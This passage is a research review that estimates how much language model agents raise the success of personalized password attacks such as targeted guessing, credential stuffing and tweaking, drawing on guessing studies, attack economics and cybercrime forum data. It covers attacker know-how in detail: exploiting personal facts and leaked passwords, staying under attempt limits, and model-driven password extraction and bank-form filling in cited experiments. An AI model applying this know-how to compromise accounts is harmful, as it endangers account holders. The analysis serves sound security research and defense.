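# How much language model agents raise the success of personalized credential attacks

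## What a personalized credential attack is and how success is measured

A personalized credential attack is an attempt to get into one particular person's account by using what the attacker knows about that person. The attacker may have personal details that people often work into their passwords, such as a name, birth date or username, which research papers call personally identifiable information (PII). The attacker may also have an old password of the same person that leaked from another service. Both help because people have to remember their passwords. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research from 1979 onward and describes passwords that cluster around familiar material: common words, names, dates, and the person's previous password.

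Attackers and researchers have exploited this for years with ordinary software. Language model agents are newer. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that plans a series of steps and uses tools such as a web browser with little human direction. The question is how much uplift an agent gives, meaning how much it increases success, scale or speed over what the same attacker achieves without it. The answer depends on what is measured, and published figures on password attacks use several measures that look similar but mean different things.

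### The kinds of attack

Take an invented user, Mira Holt, born in 1988, who has an account at a gardening forum and another at an online shop.

An attacker who tries "123456" on Mira's shop account and on ten thousand others is doing untargeted guessing, which papers call trawling. The attacker knows nothing about the owners and relies on some having picked a popular password. Someone who knows Mira's name and birth year and tries "mira1988" is doing targeted guessing. Suppose a forum Mira uses is breached and her password there, "tulip77", becomes public. Entering her username and "tulip77" at the shop is credential stuffing, and trying a variation such as "tulip78" is credential tweaking. These two attacks exploit password habits that Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, call direct reuse and indirect reuse.

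Credential stuffing is a borderline case. It uses a person's own password, but the attacker tailors nothing and can run through millions of leaked logins automatically. The other combinations depend on what information the attacker has. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) tests four cases: an attacker with no information about the person, one with personal facts, one who exploits password reuse, and one with both personal facts and old passwords. *Targeted online password guessing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had already studied the last case, and its term for a password leaked from another account, "sister password", is still used.

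### Online and offline guessing

A well-run service stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string that is easy to compute from the password but hard to turn back into it. The service adds a random value called a salt to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. An online attacker types guesses into the live login page, while an offline attacker has stolen the file of hashes and computes the hashes of guesses on private hardware to look for a match.

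A service can limit the number of guesses at its login page. For US federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a maximum in its guidelines. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row on one account before the service must disable the password, and agencies may set a lower limit. In an offline attack, the attacker guesses against a stolen file of password hashes and is limited only by computing power, which NIST's *Strength of Passwords* puts at many billions of hashes per second. At ten billion per second, a trillion guesses take 100 seconds. *MoPE* (2025), a paper on a guessing model, uses a trillion as an example of the number of guesses in an offline attack. Services can make offline guessing considerably slower by choosing a hash that takes longer to compute, but they cannot count the attacker's guesses.

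*Pushing on String*, an analysis written for system administrators, estimates that an online attacker could make at most roughly 10<sup>6</sup> guesses per account, and that a serious offline attacker should be expected to make at least roughly 10<sup>14</sup>. Both estimates are coarse, and the online one is generous, since the same analysis describes even 1,000 online guesses as harder than 100. The two figures are eight orders of magnitude apart. By these estimates, a password that withstands ten billion guesses is no safer than one that withstands ten million, because both would survive an online attack and fail against a serious offline one.

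Because of this gap, personal knowledge helps mostly in online guessing. Suppose Mira's password is 40,000th on a list of common guesses and 12th on a list made for her. Offline, an attacker with fast hardware reaches either position almost at once, so the personal list saves only a fraction of a second. With 100 tries at the login page, the common list fails and the personal one succeeds. Online guessing can also be untargeted, since an attacker can try "123456" on Mira's account without knowing anything about her. Wang and colleagues accordingly use the term "trawling" for untargeted guessing both online and offline. Tran and colleagues instead use "online" and "targeted" interchangeably, because every login attempt has to name an account.

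Researchers disagree about how often offline attacks happen. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot found in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* that they occur in much more limited circumstances than people generally believe, and in only a minority of the breaches reported in the years before the paper. The attacker needs the password file, and the passwords in it must be properly hashed, because if the service stored them in plain text there is nothing left to guess. Tran and colleagues write that nobody now considers offline guessing a real threat. That seems too strong, because their own table of recent breaches includes several thefts of hashed passwords, one of them with 44 million records. Offline guessing also helps online attackers, who can use a password recovered from a stolen file as the old password they start from.

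### How researchers test a guessing method

Researchers who study guessing do not normally break into live accounts. They take sets of passwords that criminals have already leaked, train a model on one part, and ask how quickly it would have guessed the rest. The model produces an ordered list of guesses, most likely first. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the position of account *i*'s true password on the list made for that account, and the test covers *N* accounts, then success within *k* guesses is

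$$S(k) = \frac{\text{number of accounts with } r_i \le k}{N}$$

A result of S(100) = 20% means that for one account in five the password was among the first 100 guesses.

Research on targeted guessing commonly uses a limit of 100 guesses, which comes from NIST guidance. *Pass2Edit*, a paper on credential tweaking, cites this limit, along with a finding that 65% of top sites restrict attempts in some way. Lancaster University (2016), announcing the work of Wang and colleagues, described the limit at the time as 100 attempts within 30 days. S(100) therefore measures the success of an attacker who uses every guess a fairly permissive service allows. For a service that locks the account after ten failures, the relevant measure is S(10), which can be much smaller.

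Untargeted studies allow far more guesses, so their results are of little use for judging attacks on a login page. *PagPassGPT* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets its attacker's upper limit at 10<sup>14</sup> guesses. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that re-tests six guessing models under the same conditions, uses between one million and 500 million.

Corrias and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier studies were hard to compare. Researchers had cleaned the data differently, allowed different maximum lengths (short passwords are easier to guess), made different numbers of guesses and used training sets of different sizes. Their standard procedure puts 80% of a leaked set into training and 20% into testing, deletes duplicates from the test part, and then deletes from the training part every password that also occurs in the test part. This fairly tests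 whether a model has learned how people build passwords or has just memorized a list. But with duplicates gone, "123456" counts once however many people use it, so the score is a share of distinct passwords rather than of accounts. A real attacker would keep the popular passwords and try them first.

Tests of password tweaking need two passwords from the same person. Li and Wang find them by matching email addresses across twelve leaked collections, which date from 2011 to 2021 and hold 4.8 billion passwords. In most of their scenarios, the model trains on the passwords of people who had accounts at services A and B. It then receives other people's passwords from service A and guesses their passwords at a third service, C. If service C required at least eight characters, for example, Li and Wang removed shorter passwords from the training data, as an informed attacker would.

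Some of the matched pairs are identical because the person used the same password twice. In Li and Wang's test sets, about 5% to 34% of pairs are identical. Counting them greatly changes the success rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are identical and a model guesses 175 of the other 700. A paper could truthfully report 25% (tweaking alone, with identical pairs left out), 17.5% (what tweaking adds across all pairs) or 47.5% (stuffing and tweaking together). Li and Wang leave identical pairs out of their headline rates but include them as the starting point in their graphs of success against number of guesses.

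Leaked data have faults that no splitting procedure can fix. Tran and colleagues point out that criminals obtained and spread these sets illegally, that nobody guarantees their authenticity, that some records may be fake or belong to dummy accounts, and that most sets come without the password rules that users had to follow. One widely used set started as hashes, and its plain passwords are the ones that cracking software recovered. The hardest passwords are therefore missing, which makes any model tested on the set look better than it should. Old data are also a problem, because a match between two passwords from 2011 shows how that person behaved then, and the account may have closed since. Ding Wang of Nankai University co-wrote the 2016, 2025 and 2026 papers on targeted guessing cited above, which helps in comparing their numbers but makes agreement among them somewhat weaker evidence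 than agreement among independent researchers.

### Success, volume, cost and time

Success within *k* guesses is a rate per account. The harm an attacker does also depends on how many accounts they target and how much money and time each one takes. The invented figures below compare an attack done by hand with two possible improvements on it.

| | By hand | By hand, better guesses | With an agent, same guesses |
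|---|---|---|---|
| Success per account | 2% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Accounts attacked | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost per account | $20 | $20 | $2 |
| Time per account | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Correct passwords expected | 2 | 2.5 | 20 |

All three attackers spend $2,000 and 100 hours. The agent guesses no better than the person did, so a test that measures only success within *k* guesses would show no uplift, even though the agent has ten times as many total successes. The table overstates the agent's advantage if an attacker working by hand starts with the most promising targets, as is probably the case, because it assumes that the additional 900 people's credentials are as easy to guess as those of the first 100.

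In published results too, the success rate alone can fail to reflect a gain in speed. Zou and colleagues compressed their language model into a smaller one that generated untargeted guesses 11.5 times faster without significantly reducing the success rate.

Cost also determines which accounts are worth attacking. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (Yu, 2022) says that most individual accounts do not deserve an attacker's concentrated attention, and that only important ones, tied to work, money or sensitive documents, might. This depends on the cost of an attempt. If an account is worth $200 to the attacker and the chance of success is 2%, an attempt returns $4 on average, so it is profitable at $2 per attempt but not at $20.

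Papers usually report improvements in success rate in relative terms, so the same percentage can describe different absolute gains. A 25% relative improvement could raise the success rate from 20% to 25%, which is 50 more correct passwords per 1,000 accounts, or from 2% to 2.5%, which is 5 more.

Abstracts do not always specify whether a percentage gain is relative or in percentage points, but readers can often work it out. Li and Wang report a success rate of 25.40% against ordinary users within 100 guesses, which they describe as up to 119.0% higher than competing methods. That gain must be relative, since no rate can rise by 119 percentage points. If both numbers came from the same test, the weakest competitor would have scored about 11.6%. Zou and colleagues report that their model, given personal facts, guesses between 12.54% and 31.63% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 guesses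 and beats its closest rival by 15.10% to 45.98%. This gain must also be relative, because a method that guesses at most 31.63% of passwords cannot lead by 45.98 percentage points, and the lead in points is therefore much smaller than those percentages suggest.

### From a correct password to an open account

Every rate so far counts correct passwords, but account compromise means actual access, and a correct password may not be enough to get it. *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication* (Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, 2015) criticizes password research for concentrating on what is easy to formalize, when the real aim of a service is to protect accounts and data. It describes login at large web services as a classification problem, in which the service weighs the password along with many other signals before letting anyone in. A service may also require multi-factor authentication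 (MFA), a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone. A test on leaked data can measure only the share of passwords a method finds, not the share of those that open the account. If a method finds 25% of passwords and 40% of those open the account, both figures invented, the compromise rate is 10%.

An attacker can also get into an account without learning the password. NIST calls the process for replacing a lost login method the weak point in many systems, because services tend to use cheaper and less secure checks there. The compromise rate can therefore be high even when the guessing rate is low.

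Phishing is a separate attack in which the attacker poses as the genuine service so that the victim hands over the password. Most phishing uses no personal knowledge, but it counts as a personalized credential attack when the attacker uses personal information to tailor the deception to one person. NIST notes that phishing works as well on a long, complex password as on a simple one, so studies of it have to count the people deceived rather than measure success within *k* guesses.

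## Three views on how much language model agents add

Opinions fall roughly into three views. The scale view is that agents matter because they make it practical to target many people individually. The reuse view is that agents add little because most successful attacks already rely on leaked and reused passwords. The defense view is that login defenses determine whether an attack succeeds, however good the guesses are. Few writers have argued for any of these views with personalized credential attacks specifically in mind. Most of the arguments come from work on cybercrime in general, some of which is older than language models.

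### Why targeted attacks were rare

In 2011, two researchers at Microsoft tried to explain why so few people get hacked. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, cite a survey in which 20% of users had a pet's name or a significant date as a password and 90% shared passwords across accounts. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked at under 5% a year. Their explanation is that an attacker who goes after a large population needs the attack to pay on average, counting the failures. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from attacking *N* people is

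$$U = (1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i G_i - C(N)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that person *i* falls to the attack, *G<sub>i</sub>* is what the attacker gains from that person, and *C(N)* is the cost of attacking everyone. The term *s* is the chance that the service provider stops the fraud even though the attacker has the password.

Their main example is a $100 bank account whose password is the name of the owner's dog. Suppose that 1% of customers choose such a password, and that software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Then only one person in a million is open to the attack, and the average return is a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts, and each attacker's average return falls to a ten-thousandth of a cent per person. The attack would lose money even though it would certainly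 work on somebody.

Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, as with bulk phishing email. It is non-scalable if the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. One of Herley's examples is guessing a password from the name of the user's dog or favorite sports team. Attackers using non-scalable methods have to choose their targets well, which is hard when good targets are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the signs of a good target must be 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else.

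Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, had already concluded that effort on individuals pays only against people of unusually high value, so most people never experience such an attack. Roitzsch (2010), in slides on that paper titled *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, says that adding a personal touch to a mass attack may raise the yield 4.5 times but must add less than $0.00002 to the cost, presumably per person.

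### The scale view

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will overturn these economics. Until now, they write, attackers have had to choose between depth, which means spending a lot of effort on one valuable target such as a bank, and breadth, which means running one generic attack against millions of people. Credential stuffing is one of their examples of breadth, and a determined attempt on one chosen account is an example of depth. Ordinary people have been fairly safe from determined attempts because human attention is expensive. A language model can read each victim's material and adapt to it without a person's help, so attackers who use one may no longer have to choose.

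They set this out in what they call a toy model, adapted from earlier work on the economics of ransomware:

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per exploit} \times \text{number of people affected}) - \text{cost of finding and building the exploit}$$

An attacker can make an attack more valuable by getting more from each victim, reaching more victims, or spending less on development. High development costs used to force attackers to target many people at once, and they could not afford to tailor attacks at that scale. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to lower development costs, which would make software with few users worth attacking, and to raise the profit from each victim through tailoring.

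The model needs a small change to fit personalized credential attacks, where the main expense is researching each person. An attacker pays development costs once but pays for research again with every target. With that cost written separately,

$$V = N(pG - c) - F$$

where *p* is the chance of getting into an account, *G* is the gain from an opened account, *c* is the cost per person and *F* is the one-time cost. For the $200 account with a 2% chance of success, *pG* is $4, so each additional target loses the attacker $16 at a cost of $20 per person and earns $2 at a cost of $2. If the one-time cost is $1,000, the attacker breaks even at 500 people and makes $19,000 from 10,000. To make the attack pay, the agent only has to bring the cost per person below the average return.

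An agent might also raise the average return. In the dog's-name example, suppose an agent could find the dog's name for half of all people and the bank username for half, instead of 1% in each case. Only 1% of customers have chosen such a password, so one person in 400 would be open to the attack. The average return would be 25 cents per person instead of a hundredth of a cent, and the attack would pay if the agent cost less than that. With 100 equally equipped rivals, the agent would have to cost less than a quarter of a cent per person.

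Carlini and colleagues also argue that unreliability matters less to criminals than to other users of language models. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This is true of attacks that can be repeated freely, but less so of online guessing, where a wrong birth year wastes some of a limited number of guesses and failed attempts may alert the service.

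Their experiments mostly concern what an attacker can do after breaking in. In one, they searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The model cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, and the conventional tool cost $1.50. The improvement in detection is real, but the passwords were written out in the emails, so the model did not have to guess any.

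Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help attackers guess passwords and answers to security questions by collecting facts about a person and generating guesses directly from those facts. They did not test this prediction, which the paper lists among attacks they consider feasible but could not easily test in a realistic and ethical way. Their one example is an attacker who has a password hash from a breach and can guess offline, where personal knowledge usually helps least.

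They also wrote in May 2025 that the paper's attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable "for now". They expected this to change soon because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years. How much further the price must fall depends on the attack. They estimated that having a model examine one image cost about one cent, 500 times the $0.00002 limit in Roitzsch's slides, but that limit assumes the tiny returns of a mass attack. An attacker who spends even a few cents per person needs more valuable accounts or a much higher success rate.

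### The reuse view

Florêncio and Herley point out that a profitable attack may never happen, because attackers choose whatever pays best. Their example is a flaw in the Chip and PIN system for bank cards that let a thief use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. Criminals had little reason to exploit it because European shops also accepted US cards, which did not have Chip and PIN.

The same reasoning applies to passwords. An attacker with an agent has to do better than one who buys a list of leaked logins and tries them automatically. Such lists are plentiful. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of an online fraud forum, mentions that Genesis Market had traded in about 1.5 million compromised digital identities before police seized it in 2023. It adds that markets like RaidForums supplied credential stuffing on an industrial scale.

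Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue more broadly that AI has changed little for ordinary criminals, though they write about cybercrime in general, not reused passwords. They selected 97,895 AI-related discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 out of a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels, and analyzed about 3,200 of the threads closely. They argue that most cybercrime already relied on ready-made scripts and other resources, so a lack of programming skill was not what held criminals back. Beginners found AI coding tools less useful than those scripts.

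They found almost no discussion of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime. They also found no market in such services, which they would have expected to see by then if the agents worked well. When they extended the data to July 2026, they found that forum members had widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for ordinary programming and were using agents mainly for dull administrative tasks and running bots. They advise governments and industry not to panic.

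Hughes and colleagues also argue that what experienced researchers can do in a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, since an older and simpler method may cost less and already fit into the criminals' business. This general objection to laboratory demonstrations applies to the experiments of Carlini and colleagues.

The fraud forum that Sundriyal and colleagues studied gives similar evidence. Only 0.30% of about 373,000 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026 contained a term related to AI. The share was 1.04% in the hacking community, but 0.05% (three mentions) in the one about exploiting banks and 0.04% (five mentions) in the one about laundering money. The researchers nevertheless describe the uptake of AI as rapid, because mentions per month rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT.

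Counts like these measure what criminals talk about, and someone who has an agent collect names and birth dates has no need to mention it on a forum. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums reveal little about closed groups and larger criminal operations. This weakens their findings as evidence against the scale view, because Carlini and colleagues have in mind a technically capable, moderately well-funded group, not the beginners who ask for help on forums.

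The economics also give the reuse view less support than they seem to. Florêncio and Herley doubted that reused passwords pay at scale. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords, 1% of their owners use the same password at a bank, and software can work out the bank username for 1% of those owners. The attacker then has about a one in ten chance of getting into a single bank account. If the bank used email addresses as usernames and the attacker had those, the same list would open about ten accounts. Finding less obvious usernames is a small research task that an agent might do, so agents could make reused passwords more valuable.

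Attackers who have the same leaked list also compete with each other, because they can all open the same accounts and end up sharing the proceeds. Guesses tailored to one person might open an account that no other attacker has reached.

### The defense view

In Florêncio and Herley's equation, the factor (1 − *s*) multiplies the gain from every victim. If a bank stops 99% of fraud, the return on any attack falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the 25 cents in the agent version of the dog's-name example becomes a quarter of a cent. Better guessing cannot make up for this. An attacker who guesses 2% of passwords would need a hundredfold improvement to restore the original return, but guessing every password would be only a fiftyfold improvement. Florêncio and Herley suggest that improving fraud detection may be a bank's best investment, since it also protects careless customers.

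Herley adds that a thief who has a bank password still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so the thief needs intermediaries who will accept the money and send it on in a form that no one can reverse. The supply of these intermediaries limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

Limits on guessing also reduce the value of a better guesser. *Pushing on String* estimates the limits for online and offline guessing, and extra password strength is wasted in the gap between them. An attacker's improvements can be wasted similarly. A model that reaches the right password on guess 10,000 instead of guess 1,000,000 still fails at a login page that allows 100 guesses. Even a correct guess may not open the account if the service also checks other signals.

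Most of this work predates language model agents, but it extends easily to them. A limit of ten attempts stops an agent just as it stops a person. For example, Carlini and colleagues gave a model control of a logged-in session on a real bank's website, and it filled in the forms for a $500 transfer at a cost of about $3. But they note that the bank asks for a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient, so the attack would not have worked on a real customer.

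The defense view's weak point is that *s* varies between services and attackers can influence it. One finding is that 65% of top sites restrict login attempts in some way. If so, about a third do not, and an agent could concentrate on those. Limits on each account also don't restrict how many accounts an attacker can try, so an attacker with a short personal list for each of 10,000 people can stay under the limit on every account. Services can respond by looking for signs of automation across many logins. But Hughes and colleagues found that hiding such signs is one of the few areas where criminals had put generative AI to real use, mainly for social media bots, romance scams and spam websites. If the same techniques work at login pages, *s* will fall.

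### Where the views agree and where they part

The three views are largely compatible. The scale view is mainly about the cost per person, the reuse view about how agents compare with a cheap alternative, and the defense view about what happens after a correct guess. All three would be partly right if an agent started from a leaked password, looked up where else its owner had accounts, and succeeded only at the services with weak defenses. The sources also differ in timing, since Carlini and colleagues were predicting what would happen as prices fell, while Hughes and colleagues describe what forum users were doing up to mid-2026.

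The views conflict over whether agents open many accounts that leaked passwords would not, and over how many accounts are poorly enough defended for this to matter. That depends on seven narrower questions:

1. Do personal facts help in guessing a password? In the dog's-name example, only 1% of customers chose such a password, and no amount of research by an agent can raise the success rate above that.
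2. Do old passwords help more than personal facts? If they do, and if most targets have one in a leak, there is less for an agent to add. A University of Chicago study looked at this for the accounts of one institution.
3. Do language models guess better than earlier methods? The scale view does not depend on it, since an agent could use an older guessing program and still save labor.
4. Do agents gather facts reliably? Confusing two people with the same name could waste every guess the login page allows.
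5. Can agents complete a compromise? If a person has to step in each time a service asks for more than the password, the cost per account goes back up.
6. Do attackers use agents in this way? Forum posts are indirect evidence, and reports on actual attacks, such as Google's threat reports from 2026, are more direct.
7. How many accounts do defenses leave exposed? The answer depends on how well measures such as MFA work and on how many accounts have them.

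## How much do personal facts help in guessing a password?

Personal facts make a password several times easier to guess within a few attempts, at least on the leaked data researchers have tested. The attacker in these tests does not have an old password from the target. In the clearest comparison, personal facts raised the share of accounts guessed within five attempts from 0.9% to 4.8%. But that comparison used data from one Chinese website, leaked in 2014, and gave the attacker complete and correct facts about every target.

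### How often passwords contain personal facts

To count personal facts in passwords, researchers need a leak that also contains reliable information about the owners, and such leaks are rare. *A Study of Personal Information in Human-chosen Passwords and Its Security Implications* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2016) used a leak from 12306, the official booking site for Chinese railways. Customers had to register with a real identity number, so the facts are probably accurate. The researchers compared 131,389 passwords with each owner's name, birth date, email address, phone number, username and identity number. They found at least one of these, or a recognizable part of one, in 60.1% of the passwords. Birth dates, usernames and names each appeared in more than a fifth of the passwords, and phone and identity numbers each appeared in under 3%.

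The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Li and colleagues also scored each password by how much of it consists of personal facts:

$$\text{Coverage} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{l_i^2}{L^2}$$

Here *L* is the length of the password and *l<sub>i</sub>* is the length of the *i*-th piece that matches a fact. Mira's "mira1988" has two matching pieces of four characters each, so it scores (16 + 16)/64 = 0.5. A password that consists of a single fact scores 1, and 10.5% of the railway passwords did. Another 9.9% scored zero, so by this measure about 90% contain personal facts, rather than 60%. The figure is higher because any two matching characters raise the score, and two digits of a phone number can easily appear in a password by chance. The 10.5% is more useful for judging the risk, because a whole password of six or more characters rarely matches a fact by accident. It is also far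 higher than the 1% in the dog's-name example.

*Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) cites a lower range for other groups of users, 37% to 51%, from 2016 work by Wang and colleagues. In the railway data, 61.0% of men's passwords contained a personal fact, compared with 54.1% of women's, and men were almost twice as likely to use their names. Men owned more than 90% of the accounts, so the overall figure mostly reflects their passwords.

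People probably use personal facts in passwords because they are easy to remember. In *Making the Memorable Unguessable*, Adjei and Vargas Martin (2026) gave 60 people a series of recall tests and found that passwords built from fragments of their own details were easier to remember than random ones. Strict password rules do not necessarily prevent this, as Tran and colleagues list adding a name or birth date among the ways people get around such rules.

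### How facts change the order of guesses

A targeted guessing model estimates Pr(*w* | *f*), the probability that someone with personal facts *f* chose the password *w*. It then tries passwords from the most probable to the least. If the estimates are accurate, the expected success within *k* guesses is

$$S(k) = \text{average over people of } \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Pr(w_j \mid f)$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>k</sub>* are the *k* most probable passwords for that person. An untargeted attacker leaves out *f* and uses the same list for everyone.

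Suppose that 2% of people use their first name followed by their birth year as their password. Hardly anyone overall uses "mira1988", so it ranks low on a list of common passwords. But for someone called Mira born in 1988, its probability is 2%, which puts it ahead of "123456", the choice of fewer than 0.3% of the railway customers. Accurate facts cannot reduce a good model's success rate, because the model could always ignore them, but wrong facts can reduce it by moving useless guesses up the list.

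Li and colleagues applied this idea in their model, Personal-PCFG. It extends probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), an untargeted method that learns from leaked passwords how people combine letters, digits and symbols. Li's team trained both models on half of the railway accounts and tested them on the other half, giving Personal-PCFG all six kinds of facts. Within five guesses, Personal-PCFG found 4.8% of the passwords and ordinary PCFG found 0.9%. PCFG needed around 2,000 more guesses to reach 4.8%. At limits of up to 100 guesses, Personal-PCFG found between four and seven times as many passwords as PCFG.

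The five most common passwords in the railway data cover 0.9% of the accounts, so no untargeted attacker could have done noticeably better with five guesses than this one did. The targeted model's advantage at five guesses therefore does not come from comparing it with a weak untargeted model. The results for larger numbers of guesses are less certain because both models used a word list taken from the test passwords. A real attacker would not have that list, so both success rates are probably too high.

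Even so, the first five guesses missed most passwords that contain a personal fact. An attacker who knows someone's birth date still doesn't know whether the password contains it, how the person wrote it or what else is in the password.

In an offline attack, Personal-PCFG needed 500,000 guesses to match what PCFG achieved with more than 200 million, but fast hardware can make either number of guesses in a fraction of a second.

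Later in 2016, Wang and colleagues introduced TarGuess, a set of seven models for attackers with different kinds of information. Within 100 guesses, TarGuess-I, which uses only personal facts, found 46% more passwords of ordinary users than the best earlier method, and 142% more passwords of security-savvy users. Both gains are relative to that earlier method, so they do not measure how much personal facts add to untargeted guessing. The larger gain also does not mean that security-savvy users are easier targets.

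### Success within ten guesses

The 2026 study by Zou, Wang and Duan includes results for ten guesses, which is closer to what a strict login page allows. It focuses on attackers who have learned part of a password, for instance by watching or listening to someone type it. The researchers gave their model each person's name, birth date, email address and username, plus a phone number for the Chinese accounts. They then measured how much it helped to also know the password's length and one of its characters.

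Within ten guesses, knowing the password's length raised the success rate by 47% to 82%. Also knowing one character roughly doubled the rate compared with personal facts alone, to between 7% and 29%. The table gives the average relative gain from knowing both the length and one character.

| Leaked accounts | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12306, Chinese railway site | 342% | 123% | 49% |
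| Dodonew, Chinese online shop | 165% | 89% | 40% |
| 000Webhost, English-language web host | 280% | 156% | 87% |
| Rootkit, English-language security forum | 341% | 97% | 53% |

These averages come from repeated samples of 1,000 accounts and are imprecise. For 000Webhost at ten guesses, the 95% range is 96% to 239%. Still, the gains shrink on all four sites as the attacker makes more guesses. Extra information helps most when the attacker has few guesses, because more guesses can make up for not having it.

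An agent searching the web would not normally learn a password's length or one of its characters, so the success rate with personal facts alone is more relevant. That rate can be estimated from the gains. For Dodonew, a rate of 29% after an 89% gain implies about 15% with personal facts alone. For the English-language sites, 7% after a gain of 97% to 156% implies about 3%. So with complete facts and ten guesses, the attacker fails on roughly 85% to 97% of accounts.

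Many of the attacker's successes come from the first few guesses. On Dodonew, the same estimation method gives a success rate of at most about 25% within 100 guesses, compared with 15% within ten, so lowering the limit from 100 guesses to ten would prevent less than half of the successes. Real limits can be much looser. Zou and colleagues cite a measurement of ten leading websites in which even the strictest allowed 3,600 attempts a month.

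### How far the results carry

The accounts in these tests are not a random sample of users. According to reports cited by Li and colleagues, the railway data was compiled by trying logins leaked from other sites. If so, it contains only people who had reused a password. Researchers built two of the four sets in the 2026 study, Dodonew and 000Webhost, by matching email addresses across leaks, so the account owners in those sets appear in more than one leak. People who reuse passwords may also be more likely to base them on personal facts, which would make the success rates too high for users in general, but none of these studies tests that.

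The age of the data is a bigger problem. The Dodonew passwords leaked in 2011, the railway ones in 2014 and the 000Webhost ones in 2015. The 2026 study also uses passwords from a 2024 breach of an English-language news site, but only in tests without personal facts. Adjei and Vargas Martin avoided old leaks by creating their own data, with 150 records from volunteers and 850 synthetic ones. But the passwords came from a generator, so this data cannot be used to measure how often people include personal facts in their passwords today.

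Much of the evidence is also Chinese. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared 73.1 million Chinese passwords with 33.2 million English ones in *Birthday, Name and Bifacial-security* and found distinctive patterns in the Chinese set. The railway passwords contain many more digits than English speakers typically use, which may make birth dates more common in them. The 2026 results also seem to show a regional difference, with much lower success on the English-language sites, but they cannot separate the effect of language from that of users' expertise or the facts available. The English-language sites were a web host and a security forum, whose users probably knew more about passwords than rail passengers or shoppers, and only the Chinese tests supplied phone numbers.

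Site rules have changed too. The railway site apparently required only six characters. Adjei and Vargas Martin cite guidance that recommends at least 15 for a password used without a second factor, and they note that some services reject passwords containing the username. Longer passwords should be harder to guess, but people may reach the minimum by adding more personal facts. Password managers have a clearer effect, because the random passwords they generate contain no personal facts.

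Finally, the researchers supplied complete and correct facts, while a real attacker has to find them. Errors would have to be very common to cancel the advantage in the railway test. Even if wrong facts made all five guesses fail, the targeted attacker would match the untargeted one with correct facts for only 19% of people, since 19% of 4.8% is 0.9%. This calculation leaves out the effort of finding the facts, which may be high for people who reveal little about themselves.

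An attacker usually needs a username or email address to attempt a login, and usernames appeared in 23.6% of the railway passwords. Part of the gain that Li and colleagues measured was therefore available without any research. An agent's research could contribute only the rest of the gain, and their results do not show how large that is.

### What the results mean for the three views

The scale view needs personal facts to be worth more than they cost to collect. If *G* is the value of an opened account, research pays for itself when the cost per person is below

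$$(S_{\text{facts}} - S_{\text{common}}) \times G$$

where the two success rates are for personal guesses and common passwords at the same limit. With the railway figures for five guesses and a $200 account, this comes to 3.9% of $200, or $7.80. For the English-language sites, the estimate of 3% within ten guesses has no matching untargeted figure. The ten most common railway passwords cover 1.3% of accounts, and using that as a stand-in gives about $3.40. An agent that costs $2 per person would be worth using in both cases, and a human researcher who costs $20 would not. The margin is thin, though. If only 40% of correct passwords opened the account, the amounts would fall to $3.12 and $1.36, and they would fall further if the username accounted for much of the gain.

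This supports the scale view that cheaper research could make more people worth targeting, but only if agents find enough correct facts at that lower cost. It also gives the defense view some support, because most accounts withstand ten well-informed guesses. Attempt limits alone support that view less, since a targeted attacker makes the best guesses first.

The tests provide little direct evidence about the reuse view, because they exclude old passwords. But if the reports about the railway data are right, credential stuffing had already opened every account that Li and colleagues used to demonstrate the value of personal facts, so an attacker with those leaked logins did not need to guess passwords from facts such as birthdays.

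A large service could settle much of the uncertainty by testing guesses against its users' current passwords. With their consent, it could do this inside its systems when they log in, without storing the passwords in readable form or exposing them to researchers. It would need four lists of guesses for each account: one based on common passwords, one that adds the username and email address, one that also adds facts an agent found, and one based on facts the user had confirmed. Comparing success rates at five, ten and 100 guesses would show how much the agent's research adds to what the attacker already has, and how much it loses through missing or wrong facts. Separating the results by language, password age and site rules would show whether the old Chinese figures still apply. If the agent's facts raised the success rate within ten guesses by only half a percentage point, they would be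 worth at most $1 on a $200 account.

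## How much do old and reused passwords help?

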